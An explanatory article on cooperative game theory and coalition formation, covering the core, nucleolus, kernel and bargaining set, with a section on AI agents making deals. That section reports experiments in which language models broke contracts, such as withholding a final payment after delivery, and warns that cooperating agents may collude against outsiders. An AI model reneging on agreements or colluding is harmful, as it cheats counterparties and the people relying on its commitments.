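# Coalition formation and cooperative game theory among AI agents

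## What is a coalitional game?

Cooperative game theory is the part of game theory that deals with agents who can make binding agreements. It covers which groups of agents will work together and how each group will divide what it earns. The agents can be people, firms, political parties, states or computer programs. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence have used the theory to design programs that team up, share out tasks and split the proceeds. The theory's basic object is the coalitional game, which consists of a list of agents and the amount that each possible group of them could earn by itself.

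Non-cooperative game theory, the other half of the subject, starts from the moves of individual players. The two halves differ in how agreements are enforced. In a non-cooperative game, players can reach only self-enforcing agreements, in which each player does best by keeping its word (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). Cooperative theorists assume that agreements are binding because something outside the game, such as a court, makes it unprofitable to break them.

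A small market from Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, shows how much turns on this. A seller offers an item at a fixed price, and a buyer must decide whether to buy before learning its quality. A high-quality sale gives the seller 0 and the buyer 3, a medium one gives them 3 and 2, and a low one gives them 4 and 0. Without a sale both get 0. If they meet only once, the seller does best by handing over low quality, and the buyer gains nothing by buying. Both would prefer the medium deal to no sale, but neither can rely on it. A contract that a court will enforce puts the medium deal within reach, and the pair can then turn to which deal to sign. (If the two meet every day and care enough about the future, they may not need the court. Kalai notes that self-interest can then sustain any average of the four outcomes, which leaves open which one they should settle on.)

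Non-cooperative theorists specify who moves when and who knows what, and ask which move each player will make. Serrano considers this detail a strength, but also a weakness because changing the details can change the predictions. Cooperative theorists leave out these details and model only what each group can achieve.

### One number for every group

In a game with three agents, A, B and C, any non-empty group of them is a coalition, including a single agent on its own. The grand coalition is the group that contains all the agents. The number of possible coalitions rises from seven with three agents to more than a million with twenty.

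The characteristic function, written v, assigns to every coalition S the value v(S) that S can secure by itself. Suppose that no agent earns anything alone, and that the larger groups earn these amounts, in dollars a day:

- v(AB) = 90
- v(AC) = 80
- v(BC) = 70
- v(ABC) = 120

*Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013), a survey of the field for computer scientists, takes these four numbers from earlier work by Kahan and Rapoport. Using this notation means assuming that every agent knows all the numbers and that v(AB) is 90 whatever C does, so an agent outside a coalition can neither help nor harm it.

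A coalition's value belongs to the group, and its members still have to share it. The usual assumption is transferable utility, which means that a coalition can divide its value among its members in any proportion, with money as the standard example. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern assumed that everyone in an economy pursues money, which people can divide as finely as they like and transfer to anyone else. They called their attitude to utility "mainly opportunistic" because they wanted to work on a different problem.

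Whether utility is transferable can determine whether agents carry out the best joint plan. *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) describes three software agents on a grid, each with a hole to fill with a tile, who can save effort by helping one another. Agent 1 and either of the others save 12 units as a pair, 6 for each. Agents 2 and 3 save nothing as a pair. All three together save 17, the best total available, but agent 1 does most of the work under that plan and saves only 4. Since the agents cannot transfer savings in arbitrary amounts, agent 1 prefers a pair, and the best plan fails. With transferable utility, the other two, who save 13 between them, could transfer 3 to agent 1. The savings would then be 7, 5 and 5, and no pair could do better by itself.

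Agents A, B and C can sort themselves into separate coalitions in five ways, and theorists call each way a coalition structure.

| Coalition structure | Total earned |
|---|---|
| A, B and C each alone | 0 |
| A with B, C alone | 90 |
| A with C, B alone | 80 |
| B with C, A alone | 70 |
| A, B and C together | 120 |

In this table, merging two coalitions never lowers their total value, so the game is superadditive. This means that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any two coalitions S and T with no members in common. Not all games are superadditive. Many theorists assume they are, arguing that two groups that merge can always carry on as before, but *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) points out that merging can add communication overhead, risk antitrust penalties, and leave the larger group with a harder planning problem.

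An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the value the agent adds by joining, which is v(S with the agent) minus v(S without it). A's marginal contribution to a coalition depends heavily on which agents are already in it. A adds 90 when joining B, 80 when joining C, and only 50 when joining B and C together, because those two could earn 70 without A.

The outside option is what an agent or a group gets if it makes no agreement with the others. A and B each have an outside option of 0 alone and 90 as a pair. Most of the difficulty in this game comes from the pairs' outside options.

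### Trying to divide 120

Suppose the three agents plan to work together, since that earns the most, and someone proposes an equal split of $40 each. A and B would get $80 between them, which is $10 less than they could earn without C. Both have a reason to leave, since they could then take $45 each. If they do, C drops from $40 to nothing and the total falls from $120 to $90.

The natural fix is to pay A and B the 45 each that they could get elsewhere and leave C with 30. This satisfies A and B, but A and C would then receive 75 together when they could earn 80 as a pair. The money that keeps one pair in the group comes from the third agent, who belongs to both of the other pairs.

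Letting A and B go does not help either. Suppose they are about to sign for 45 each. C, who would get nothing, can offer B 50 of the 70 that B and C would earn, and keep 20. A would then get nothing, so A can offer C 30 of the 80 that A and C would earn, and keep 50. B can then approach A, and the cycle of offers can continue. Because all this happens before anyone signs, binding agreements do not determine which deal the agents will make. They only guarantee that a deal will hold once it is made.

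Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought cycles of this kind were typical of social organisation, and they did not expect a theory to predict which alliance would form. At most, it could describe how the partners in each possible alliance would have to share the gains to keep one of them from deserting. Even after one alliance has formed, they wrote, the others "are present in a 'virtual' existence", because the partners set their shares by considering the deals they turned down. In the split of 45 and 45, for example, C gets nothing, but C can make B a better offer if B settles for less than 45.

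The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. Neither 40 each nor 45, 45 and 30 is in the core.

So the agents must decide which coalitions to form and who gets what, and they cannot settle one question before the other. An agent chooses its partners partly by the share they offer, and the share it can demand depends on which other partners it could have had. Kalai and many others simplify the problem by assuming superadditivity. The grand coalition then earns the most, so they assume that everyone joins and study only the division. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but as the equal split shows, the grand coalition may not survive a bad division, even if it would earn the most.

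### A prediction or a standard of fairness

A solution is a rule that picks one division, or a set of divisions, for every game. There are several solutions, and people use them either to predict what self-interested agents will end up doing or as a standard of fairness for deciding what each agent ought to get, as an arbitrator must. In the running example, 40 each is a poor prediction because A and B can do better without C, but an arbitrator whom all three had agreed in advance to obey could still defend it as fair.

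Kalai's example of three towns shows why a prediction may not be enough. The towns, E, W and S, each need a water purification plant. Building alone would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars. A joint plant would cost 40 for E and W, 60 for E and S, 80 for W and S, and also 80 for all three. One plant for everybody therefore saves 20 million on the 100 that they would spend separately. (To turn costs into a coalitional game, Kalai defines the value of a coalition as the money its members save by building together.)

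An equal three-way split of the bill fails because each town would pay about 26.7 million, and E can build its own plant for 20 million. Two other rules seem more sensible. The towns could pay in proportion to what each would have spent alone (16 million for E, 24 million for W and 40 million for S), or they could share the savings equally (about 13.3, 23.3 and 43.3 million). Under either rule, no town or pair of towns could save money by breaking away. E and W would pay less if the savings were shared equally, and S would pay less under the proportional rule, so the towns have to choose between the rules on grounds of fairness.

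Serrano uses the core to illustrate prediction. If any group is free to leave together, a division outside the core should not last. For fairness he turns to the Shapley value, a rule that pays agents according to their marginal contributions. Its supporters list the properties a fair division ought to have and then prove which rule has them all. Serrano admits that this sorting is too neat and that authors disagree about which solutions belong under prediction and which under fairness. It still helps to ask whether a proposed division is meant to be a prediction or to be fair, since a division can be stable only because one side has no alternatives, and few people would call it fair for that reason.

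### A short history

The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea of the core in 1881, when he studied trades that no group of traders could improve on among themselves. Game theory is usually dated to 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern published the book that introduced both the non-cooperative and the cooperative theory. For games of three or more players, they proposed a set of divisions as the solution instead of a single best one. In *A value for n-person games*, from 1953, Lloyd Shapley sought a single number for what the prospect of playing a given game is worth to each player. He kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework and stated its assumptions openly: utility is objective and transferable, games are cooperative, and the characteristic function holds everything that matters about them. In the same decade Donald Gillies put Edgeworth's idea into game-theoretic terms, for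 which Kalai also gives Shapley some credit. In 1969 David Schmeidler added the nucleolus, a rule that selects exactly one division, which is in the core whenever the core is not empty.

Computer scientists took up the theory in the 1990s. Most earlier research on negotiation between programs had dealt with two agents, or with votes that bound a whole group. Zlotkin and Rosenschein pointed out that neither covers a subgroup whose members make a deal and leave the rest out. In one of their examples, three postmen start from the same office with letters for different addresses. Each needs 4 units of work to deliver his own letters, but one postman could deliver the letters of any two with 5 units, or of all three with 8. A pair therefore saves 8 − 5 = 3 by cooperating, and the full group saves 12 − 8 = 4. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair would have to receive at least 3, which adds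 up to 9 across the three pairs. That total counts every postman twice, so the group would need at least 4.5. It has only 4, so under any division some pair can do better by leaving.

Other researchers studied how agents could get work done as well as divide the gains. In *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, Shehory and Kraus looked for ways to assign tasks to groups of agents when no single agent could do them or when a group would be more efficient. Sandholm and colleagues considered programs that negotiate over the internet for companies, which might form an alliance for one large order and then dissolve it. They dropped the assumption that bigger groups always do at least as well, which reopened the question of which coalitions should form. Three agents can form only five coalition structures, but the number grows so fast that in 1998 Sandholm and colleagues put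 the practical limit for checking every one at about 15 agents.

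## When does the theory apply to AI agents?

The calculations for A, B and C assumed that agreements are binding, coalition members can split their earnings in any proportion, outsiders cannot change what a coalition earns, and everybody knows who the agents are. AI agents in 2026 meet these conditions in some settings but not in others, and the condition that agreements are binding is the hardest to meet.

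*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests what language models do when nothing enforces a deal. In its simulation, a catering customer and a supplier negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks of payments and deliveries. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. To test whether the models would keep a contract, the researchers gave them ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that complied until it detected a breach. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol broke their contracts with this partner in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived.

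Breaches stayed about as common when the contract terms became much easier to meet, so hard contracts do not explain them. The instructions explain part of the breaching, because the researchers had told the models simply to maximise their own utility. When the researchers banned the models from being the first to breach, or told them about incentives such as repeated dealings, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The models also earned less, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out.

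### What could enforce a deal

Contract law works through the people and firms that own the agents. A court can make an owner pay damages, which gives the owner a reason to deploy an agent that keeps its contracts. The law helps less when nobody can identify the owner, when the owner is abroad or bankrupt, or when the loss is smaller than the cost of suing. Courts also refuse to enforce some agreements, such as a promise between competitors to keep prices high.

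Escrow avoids the need for a lawsuit by having a third party hold the money until the work is done. A smart contract replaces the third party with a program that releases the money when coded conditions are met. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested code-enforced deals in a board game. Two copies of a language model each have to cross a grid of coloured squares, and each holds mostly chips of one colour. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but they can break those promises. When a program carried out the transfers they had negotiated, the average joint score across six models rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

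The researchers also left some contracts in ordinary language, with another model judging at each move whether the contract covered it. On boards where neither player could finish without help, both players finished in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with the coded one. Both kinds of contract covered too few squares on average, so the players still had to arrange further help. Under the ordinary-language contracts, they proposed only half as many of these extra deals as under the coded ones, and they often gave the contract as their reason for not trading. Most of the models played each board only once under each kind of contract, and none was a leading model of 2026, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that an enforced but incomplete contract can do harm.

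Code can enforce only terms it can check, using assets it controls. It can release a payment when a report arrives, but someone still has to judge whether the report is good.

A platform operator can also freeze an agent's balance, publish its record, expel it or make moves on its behalf. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements, using six language models and four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player gains by defecting. It scored the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

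| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Agents change partners and see one another's records | 23–32% |
| Agents meet the same partners repeatedly | 59% |
| Agents can let a mediator move for them | 70% |
| Agents can sign contracts with automatic payments | 80% |

Reputation did worst of the four, although the researchers gave every agent a record it could not shed. It may do even worse outside the laboratory because, as Wyse and colleagues note, people can start and end AI agents at will, so the agents may have no lasting reputation to protect. An operator also has power only on its own platform, and the agents have to trust it.

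### Contracts inside the learning environment

Researchers who train agents in simulation can go further and make it impossible to breach an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 more, whatever the other does. Suppose both sign a binding contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If only one defects, both end up with 1.5, and if both defect, the payments cancel out. Each player now does better by cooperating, getting 2 instead of 1.5 if the other cooperates and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other defects.

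Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell built this idea into multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), one agent proposes a contract, and if the others accept, the environment moves reward between them. The researchers proved that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough and every agent can observe the whole game, all subgame-perfect equilibria reach the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best reply to the others' plans from every point in the game onwards. The researchers then trained groups of two, four and eight agents and found that agents with contracts could learn to cooperate. The journal version, by Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024), covers games ranging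 from single-move games to simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

The guarantee covers the agents' total payoff, not how they divide it. A sole proposer can offer the others barely more than they would get without a contract and keep the rest of the gain. With two proposers, the guarantee can fail. The researchers also had to design the set of possible contracts by hand for each game. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later paper, studies a principal that pays learning agents for results. It proves that the method converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it adds small extra payments to discourage agents from deviating when the learning is imprecise.

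These results show designers what binding contracts would achieve. Outside the simulation, agents still need a court, an escrow account or an operator to make their contracts binding.

### Deriving the deal from the bargaining

Cooperative theorists leave out the bargaining between players. Researchers in the Nash programme, named after the mathematician John Nash, model that bargaining as a non-cooperative game and work out which division self-interested players would reach.

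Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to split 90, and each refusal reduces the amount left to 0.9 of its value. The player who replies will accept an offer that matches what it could get by refusing and proposing next. If a proposer can expect x, it must therefore offer the other player 0.9x, so x + 0.9x = 90 and x is about 47.4. The other player gets about 42.6. As the loss from each refusal shrinks toward zero, the split approaches 45 each, which also follows from Nash's axioms for a reasonable bargain when both players would otherwise get nothing.

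With three agents, the answer depends more on the rules. Suppose a random draw picks A, B or C in each round to propose a coalition and a division, delay causes the same loss as before, and everyone always proposes the grand coalition. Each agent then expects 40 on average, so an agent that refuses an offer can expect 36 after the delay. If A is the proposer, it can offer B and C 36 each and keep 48 of the 120. Or it can propose a pair with B, offer B the same 36 and keep 54 of the 90. A prefers the pair, so everyone always proposing the grand coalition is not an equilibrium under these rules.

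Most models of this kind still assume that a deal holds once everyone has accepted it. If agents can talk but cannot make binding commitments, a deal has to be self-enforcing. The usual test is Nash equilibrium, in which no single player gains by changing its own move. This test doesn't consider whether several players could gain by changing their moves together. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1987, does consider joint changes, but it disregards any that would not last because some of the players involved would gain by a further change that would itself last.

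In the prisoner's dilemma without a contract, both players would gain by switching together from defection to cooperation. But each would then want to defect again, so the joint switch would not last, and mutual defection is coalition-proof. It is no longer coalition-proof once the contract is added. Tewolde and colleagues point out that refusing every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium in their games, since no single agent can change the outcome. But two agents who can talk could agree to sign the contract with the 1.5 payment, and neither would then gain by backing out.

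### When the gains cannot change hands

Transferable utility requires something that agents can pass to one another and that each values at the same constant rate. Money nearly qualifies when the agents work for firms. Computing time works if all the agents have more work to run, but an agent that has finished its job has no use for another hour. Credits that only one provider accepts are worth little to an agent that buys elsewhere.

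Without such a medium, theorists describe a coalition by the set of outcomes it can bring about, listing what each member would get, instead of by a single number. They call this a game with non-transferable utility. Suppose A and B each have a job to run, worth 4 to A and 3 to B if they work separately. Together they can run A's job first, which gives A 6 and B 2, or B's job first, which gives A 3 and B 5. Either order gives a total of 8, more than the 7 they get separately, but leaves one of them worse off than working alone. If A's job ran first and A paid B 1.5, A would get 4.5 and B 3.5, so both would gain by cooperating. Tossing a coin to decide the order would give them the same amounts on average, but the loser would then do better by leaving, so the toss helps only if something binds them to its result.

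How agents share may also depend on what they can trade. In the board game Wyse and colleagues used, some boards let one player finish alone while the other needed help. When they negotiated over points, only one player received any in 39% of these cases. When they negotiated over which squares to pay for, they assigned each other equal numbers of squares in 49% of cases.

### When outsiders change a coalition's value

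A characteristic function assigns agent A a single value for working alone, whatever the other agents do. But if A, B and C set prices for three rival shops, A's earnings may depend on whether B and C compete or act together, an effect called an externality. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can amount to collusion at other people's expense.

A partition function gives each coalition a value for every way the outsiders might group themselves. Suppose agents A, B and C each earn 30 when all stay apart. If B and C join, they earn 70 together and A earns only 10. If all three join, they earn 100 together.

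A's share of the 100 depends on what it assumes B and C would do if it left. If A assumes they would separate, it will refuse anything below 30. If it assumes they would stay together, it should accept anything above 10. B and C can demand 70 as a pair, so A can get at most 30. A's share must therefore be exactly 30 under the first assumption and can be anywhere from 10 to 30 under the second.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern valued a coalition by what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, which gives A 10. This value is often too low, because outsiders may not want to hurt the coalition as much as they can. Here it is realistic, because B and C would earn 70 together and only 60 apart. If they earned only 50 together, they would have reason to separate, and A could credibly claim 30.

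The extra realism requires much more information. Three agents need 10 numbers instead of 7, and ten agents need 562,595 instead of 1,023.

### Who is the player?

The name A could stand for a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for one running instance of it, or for the person or firm that the instance serves. Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first. On this view the payoffs belong to the person or firm, and so does the legal liability. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, likewise treat the institution as the player. Each institution in their model hosts a team of agents, adds up their efforts and receives one share of a freely divisible reward. (They also set every outside option to zero by assuming that only one task exists at a time, which removes the rival offers that made the game of A, B and C difficult.)

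Treating the model as the player is useful for studying which models would spread. Tewolde and colleagues did this by simulating a population in which users switch to whichever model earns more. But the same model can work for a buyer and a seller at once, and the two instances then have opposed goals. The instance could be treated as the player instead, since it makes the actual moves, though it may exist for only a few minutes. A later section discusses instances that can copy themselves.

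For most commercial agents, it makes sense to treat the owner as the player, provided that the agent does what the owner wants. An agent that pursues its own goals has to count as a player too. The theory then requires it to have reasonably consistent preferences, which language models do not always show in the experiments discussed later.

The choice of players can change the shares a great deal. If one firm owns both A and B, the game has only two players. The firm can earn 90 without C, C can earn nothing without the firm, and together they earn 120. If they split the extra 30 equally, the firm gets 105 and C gets 15. With three separate owners, C could demand more because it could offer A or B a better deal than they were offering each other. Common ownership removes that option, even though the agents' abilities are the same.

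## Which divisions will no group walk away from?

A division is in the core if it pays out everything the grand coalition earns and gives every smaller coalition at least what it could earn by itself. Let N be the grand coalition and x(S) the total that the members of S receive. A division x is in the core when

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

A, B and C earn 120 together and nothing alone, so only the pairs matter. Each pair puts a limit on what the remaining agent can get:

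- A and B need at least 90, so C can get at most 30.
- A and C need at least 80, so B can get at most 40.
- B and C need at least 70, so A can get at most 50.

These limits add up to 120, so the agents can hand out the full 120 only if each gets its maximum. The core therefore contains only one division, which gives 50 to A, 40 to B and 30 to C. The earlier cycle of rival offers cannot start from this division because every pair already receives what it could earn by leaving.

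Now suppose that coordinating all three agents costs an extra 10, so that v(ABC) = 110. The limits fall to 40 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C, which add up to only 90. The agents cannot hand out the remaining 20 without giving some pair less than it could earn on its own, so the core is empty, even though the three together earn 20 more than the best pair.

### When a core exists

Suppose each agent splits its day equally between its two possible partners. A and B work together for half a day and earn 45, A and C earn 40, and B and C earn 35. Each agent has worked one full day, and the total is 120, although the three never worked as a group. If the grand coalition earns less than 120 in a day, then however it divides the earnings, at least one pair would earn more by leaving.

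The Bondareva–Shapley theorem extends this test to any number of agents. Olga Bondareva published it in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, reached it independently. A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition S in it can have a positive weight λ(S) such that, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions containing that agent add up to 1. Grabisch (2021), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, suggests reading each weight as the share of its time that a member gives to the coalition. The core is non-empty if and only if

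Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection,

where the sum runs over the coalitions in the collection. In other words, no timetable of smaller groups earns more than the grand coalition.

In a superadditive game with three agents, the only timetable to check is the one in which each pair works together for half a day, which earns 120. The core is therefore non-empty when v(ABC) is 120, the minimum needed, and empty when v(ABC) is 110. Four agents require more checks. In one timetable that Grabisch lists, one agent spends a third of the day with each of the other three, who spend the remaining two thirds of their day working as a trio.

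One half of the proof starts with a division in the core. Multiplying each condition x(S) ≥ v(S) by the weight of S and adding the results counts every agent's pay exactly once, so the left side is v(N), and the timetable cannot earn more than that. The other half uses linear programming, a method for finding the highest or lowest value of a sum under linear constraints. By its duality theorem, the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition equals the most that any timetable can earn. If no timetable earns more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition.

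The agents can also follow the timetable themselves. If they can divide their day among pairs, and a pair earns half as much in half a day, they can earn 120 even when working as a trio earns only 110. That is enough to pay them 50, 40 and 30 again. Programs that switch easily between jobs might manage this, but agents that must commit to one long project cannot.

### Games that always have a core

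In a convex game, an agent's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. Kalai's three-town game is an example. Town E adds no savings by itself, 10 million dollars when it joins either W or S, and 20 million when it joins both.

In a convex game, having the agents join one at a time, in any order, and giving each its marginal contribution produces a core division. When a member of any coalition T joins, the agents already present include every member of T who joined earlier, and perhaps some outsiders. By convexity, the new member receives at least what it would have added to those earlier members of T alone. The members of T therefore receive at least v(T) in total, so they have no reason to leave. The divisions produced by the different joining orders are the corners of the core, and Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the Shapley value is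 their centre of gravity.

Every convex game has a core, but some games that are not convex have one too. The game of A, B and C has a core when v(ABC) is 120, even though it is not convex, because A adds 90 to B but only 50 to B and C together.

Every market game also has a core. In *On Market Games* (1968), Shapley and Shubik consider traders who start with divisible goods and can pay one another in money. A coalition's value is the most total utility its members can get by redistributing their goods among themselves. Each trader's utility is concave, so the average of two bundles of goods is worth at least as much to a trader as the two bundles are worth on average.

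Such a market passes the timetable test. For any timetable, the grand coalition can give each trader the average of the bundles it would hold in its various coalitions, weighted by time. This uses each trader's original goods exactly once, so the grand coalition has enough goods to do it. Because utility is concave, the traders get at least as much utility from these average bundles as they would from the timetable.

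Divisibility can affect whether the core is empty. Suppose a job takes two agents a whole day and three are available. Any two can earn the full fee without the third, so the core is empty.

Shapley and Shubik also proved a converse. A game can arise from a market of this kind exactly when it has a core and still has one whichever agents drop out. They give an example with four agents who earn 2 together and can share it equally without anyone wanting to leave. If the fourth agent drops out, the other three earn only 1 together, but any two of them can also earn 1, so their core is empty. A stable group can therefore become unstable when a member leaves, even if the others' abilities stay the same.

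### Measuring how far a group is from stable

The excess of a coalition S is what it could gain by leaving:

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

A positive excess gives the coalition a reason to leave. (Some authors reverse the subtraction, so a higher number means a more satisfied coalition.) In the core, no excess is above zero. The ε-core relaxes this and admits every division of v(N) in which no smaller coalition has an excess above ε. This is equivalent to charging a fee of ε to any coalition that leaves.

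When v(ABC) is 110, a fee of ε raises the three agents' limits to 40 + ε, 30 + ε and 20 + ε. These limits add up to 90 + 3ε, which must be at least 110, so the smallest workable ε is 20/3, or about 6.67. The least core is the ε-core for this smallest ε. Here it contains only one division, which gives about 46.7 to A, 36.7 to B and 26.7 to C. Every pair gets about 6.67 less than it could earn by leaving.

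ε therefore measures how much enforcement a division needs. If a platform operator held a $3.34 deposit from each agent and kept the deposit of any agent that left, no pair would profit by leaving.

*On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes another remedy, proposed by Bejan and Gómez, which raises the grand coalition's value until a core exists and pays for the increase by taxing individual players. Here the increase would have to be 10. The tax would also have to apply to agents who leave, or they could avoid it by breaking away.

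### Choosing one division with the nucleolus

The least core often contains many divisions. *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) introduced a rule that selects one of them. For each division, the rule lists the excesses of all coalitions from highest to lowest. The division with the lower highest excess is better. If two divisions tie, the rule compares the next excess on each list, and so on. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic comparison because it works like alphabetical order.

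The lecture notes *The nucleolus* give an example in which three agents earn 8 together and the pairs can earn 5, 6 and 6. The divisions (3, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 3) both have a highest excess of 1. Two pairs have that excess under (3, 3, 2), but only one does under (2, 3, 3), so (2, 3, 3) is better. The nucleolus is the division that ranks above every other in this comparison.

An example from Grabisch shows how to find it. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each earn 4 alone. In pairs, 1 and 2 earn 8, 1 and 3 earn 12, and 2 and 3 earn 16. All three together earn 24. The table gives each coalition's excess under three divisions.

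| Division | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| 6, 9, 9 | −2 | −5 | −5 | −7 | −3 | −2 |
| 6, 8, 10 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 |

All three divisions are in the core. Under the equal split, agents 2 and 3 would lose nothing by leaving as a pair, so it makes sense to shift money to them from agent 1. A linear program finds how much to shift by minimising α under the constraint that no smaller coalition has an excess above α. The lowest possible α is −2. Agent 1 then needs at least 6 and the other two need at least 18 between them, which uses up the whole 24.

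This settles agent 1's share, but agent 2 could still get anything from 6 to 10. A second linear program holds the excesses of agent 1 and of the pair 2 and 3 at −2, and minimises the highest excess among the remaining coalitions. Giving agent 2 more leaves less for the pair 1 and 3, so lowering one coalition's excess raises the other's. The lowest possible maximum is −4, which both coalitions reach when agent 2 gets 8 and agent 3 gets 10. The nucleolus is therefore (6, 8, 10). In larger games the programs continue until only one division remains. Each program has a constraint for almost every coalition, so the method takes a lot of computation when there are many agents.

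When v(ABC) is 110 in the running example, the least core contains only one division, about (46.7, 36.7, 26.7). That division is therefore also the nucleolus, and finding it takes only one program.

Schmeidler's rule gives an answer whenever the agents can divide v(N) so that each gets at least what it would earn alone. The set of such divisions is closed and bounded, so each program has an optimal solution.

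The answer is also unique. Suppose two different divisions tied for the best list. A division halfway between them would give every coalition the average of its two excesses. At the highest level of excess where the two divisions leave different coalitions dissatisfied, averaging would lower the excess of some coalitions and raise no others to that level. The halfway division would then have a better list than the best one, which is impossible.

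If the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies in it, because any division outside the core has a positive excess at the top of its list. In 1971, Elon Kohlberg found another way to recognise the nucleolus. For any chosen level of excess, the coalitions at or above that level form a balanced collection, in the same sense as in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. This rules out easy improvements. If every one of the most dissatisfied coalitions included agent C, for example, the collection would not be balanced, and the group could satisfy them all better by paying C more.

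A legal puzzle in the Talmud gives some reason to think the nucleolus is fair as well as stable. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate too small to pay them all. If the estate is 100, each gets 33⅓. If it is 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which scholars had attributed to a copying error, according to *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019).

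Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that all three cases match the nucleolus of a game in which a coalition's value is whatever remains after everyone else has been paid in full. They also found that the numbers follow a principle from another Talmudic case, in which two claimants each concede the part they do not claim and split the contested part equally. When the estate is 200, the creditors who claim 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The smaller claimant concedes 25 and they split the other 100, so they get 50 and 75. The nucleolus is the only rule that treats every pair of creditors this way.

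### Answering an objection

The core rules out a division if some coalition could do better by leaving, even if the new deal would not last. Aumann and Maschler proposed the bargaining set in 1964 to test whether a threat to leave is credible. One agent objects to another by naming a coalition it could form without the other, in which every member would get more than it gets now. The other agent can answer with a coalition that excludes the objector. This counter-offer must give every member at least what it gets now, and any member who was also in the objector's coalition at least what the objector offered. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has such an answer.

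If A, B and C divide 110 as (46.7, 36.7, 26.7), A could propose to drop C, keep 47 of the 90 that A and B can earn together, and pay B 43. But C can also offer B 43, out of the 70 that B and C can earn together, and keep 27. A gains only by offering B less than 43.3, and C can match any such offer without loss. Every other objection to this division fails in the same way.

An equal split of about 36.7 each is unstable because A can propose a deal with B that gives them 45 each. C could offer B no more than 33.3 without accepting less than 36.7 itself.

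The kernel is defined by comparing agents two at a time. In the kernel of a superadditive game, the most that any agent A could gain with allies other than B equals the most that B could gain with allies other than A. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley describe each pair as splitting the difference between what the two could impose on each other with their best allies' help (*Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*).

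In the example, A and B share the 83.3 that remains after C gets 26.7. With C's help, A could get 53.3, leaving B with 30, or B could get 43.3, leaving A with 40. Halfway between these outcomes, A gets 46.7 and B gets 36.7. The nucleolus always lies in the kernel, which lies in the bargaining set, so the kernel and the bargaining set are both nonempty when the nucleolus exists.

### Too many divisions, or one that seems unfair

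Even when a core exists, it may allow a wide range of divisions. Kalai's towns save 20 million dollars by building one plant. E and W could save 10 million as a pair, and so could E and S, but W and S could save nothing. In the core, E's share of the savings can be anything from zero to the full 20 million, so its bill can be anything from 20 million down to nothing. The nucleolus gives E 10 million in savings and W and S 5 million each, which makes the bills 10, 25 and 45 million. Neither of the rules Kalai considered gives this division.

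Market competition may not narrow the choice either. Shapley and Shubik (1975) proved in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* that, for any division in the core of a market game, some market produces the same game and has that division as its only competitive outcome. No one can tell from the characteristic function alone which of these markets the agents are in.

The core can also be very one-sided. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, and two sellers each have one that is worthless to them. The buyer and either seller can create the full $100 without the other seller, so in the core the buyer gets all $100 and the sellers get nothing. Grabisch makes the same point with two right gloves and one left glove.

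The nucleolus gives the same division, because it lies in the core. The bargaining set also leaves the sellers with nothing. If one seller received any money, the buyer could object by turning to the other, and the first seller could not counter, since the sellers earn nothing without a buyer.

This prediction is less strange than it looks, because two sellers with nothing to lose can keep undercutting each other. The result is less extreme when the sellers value their items differently. If one seller values its item at $30 and the other at $40, the first sells at a price between $30 and $40.

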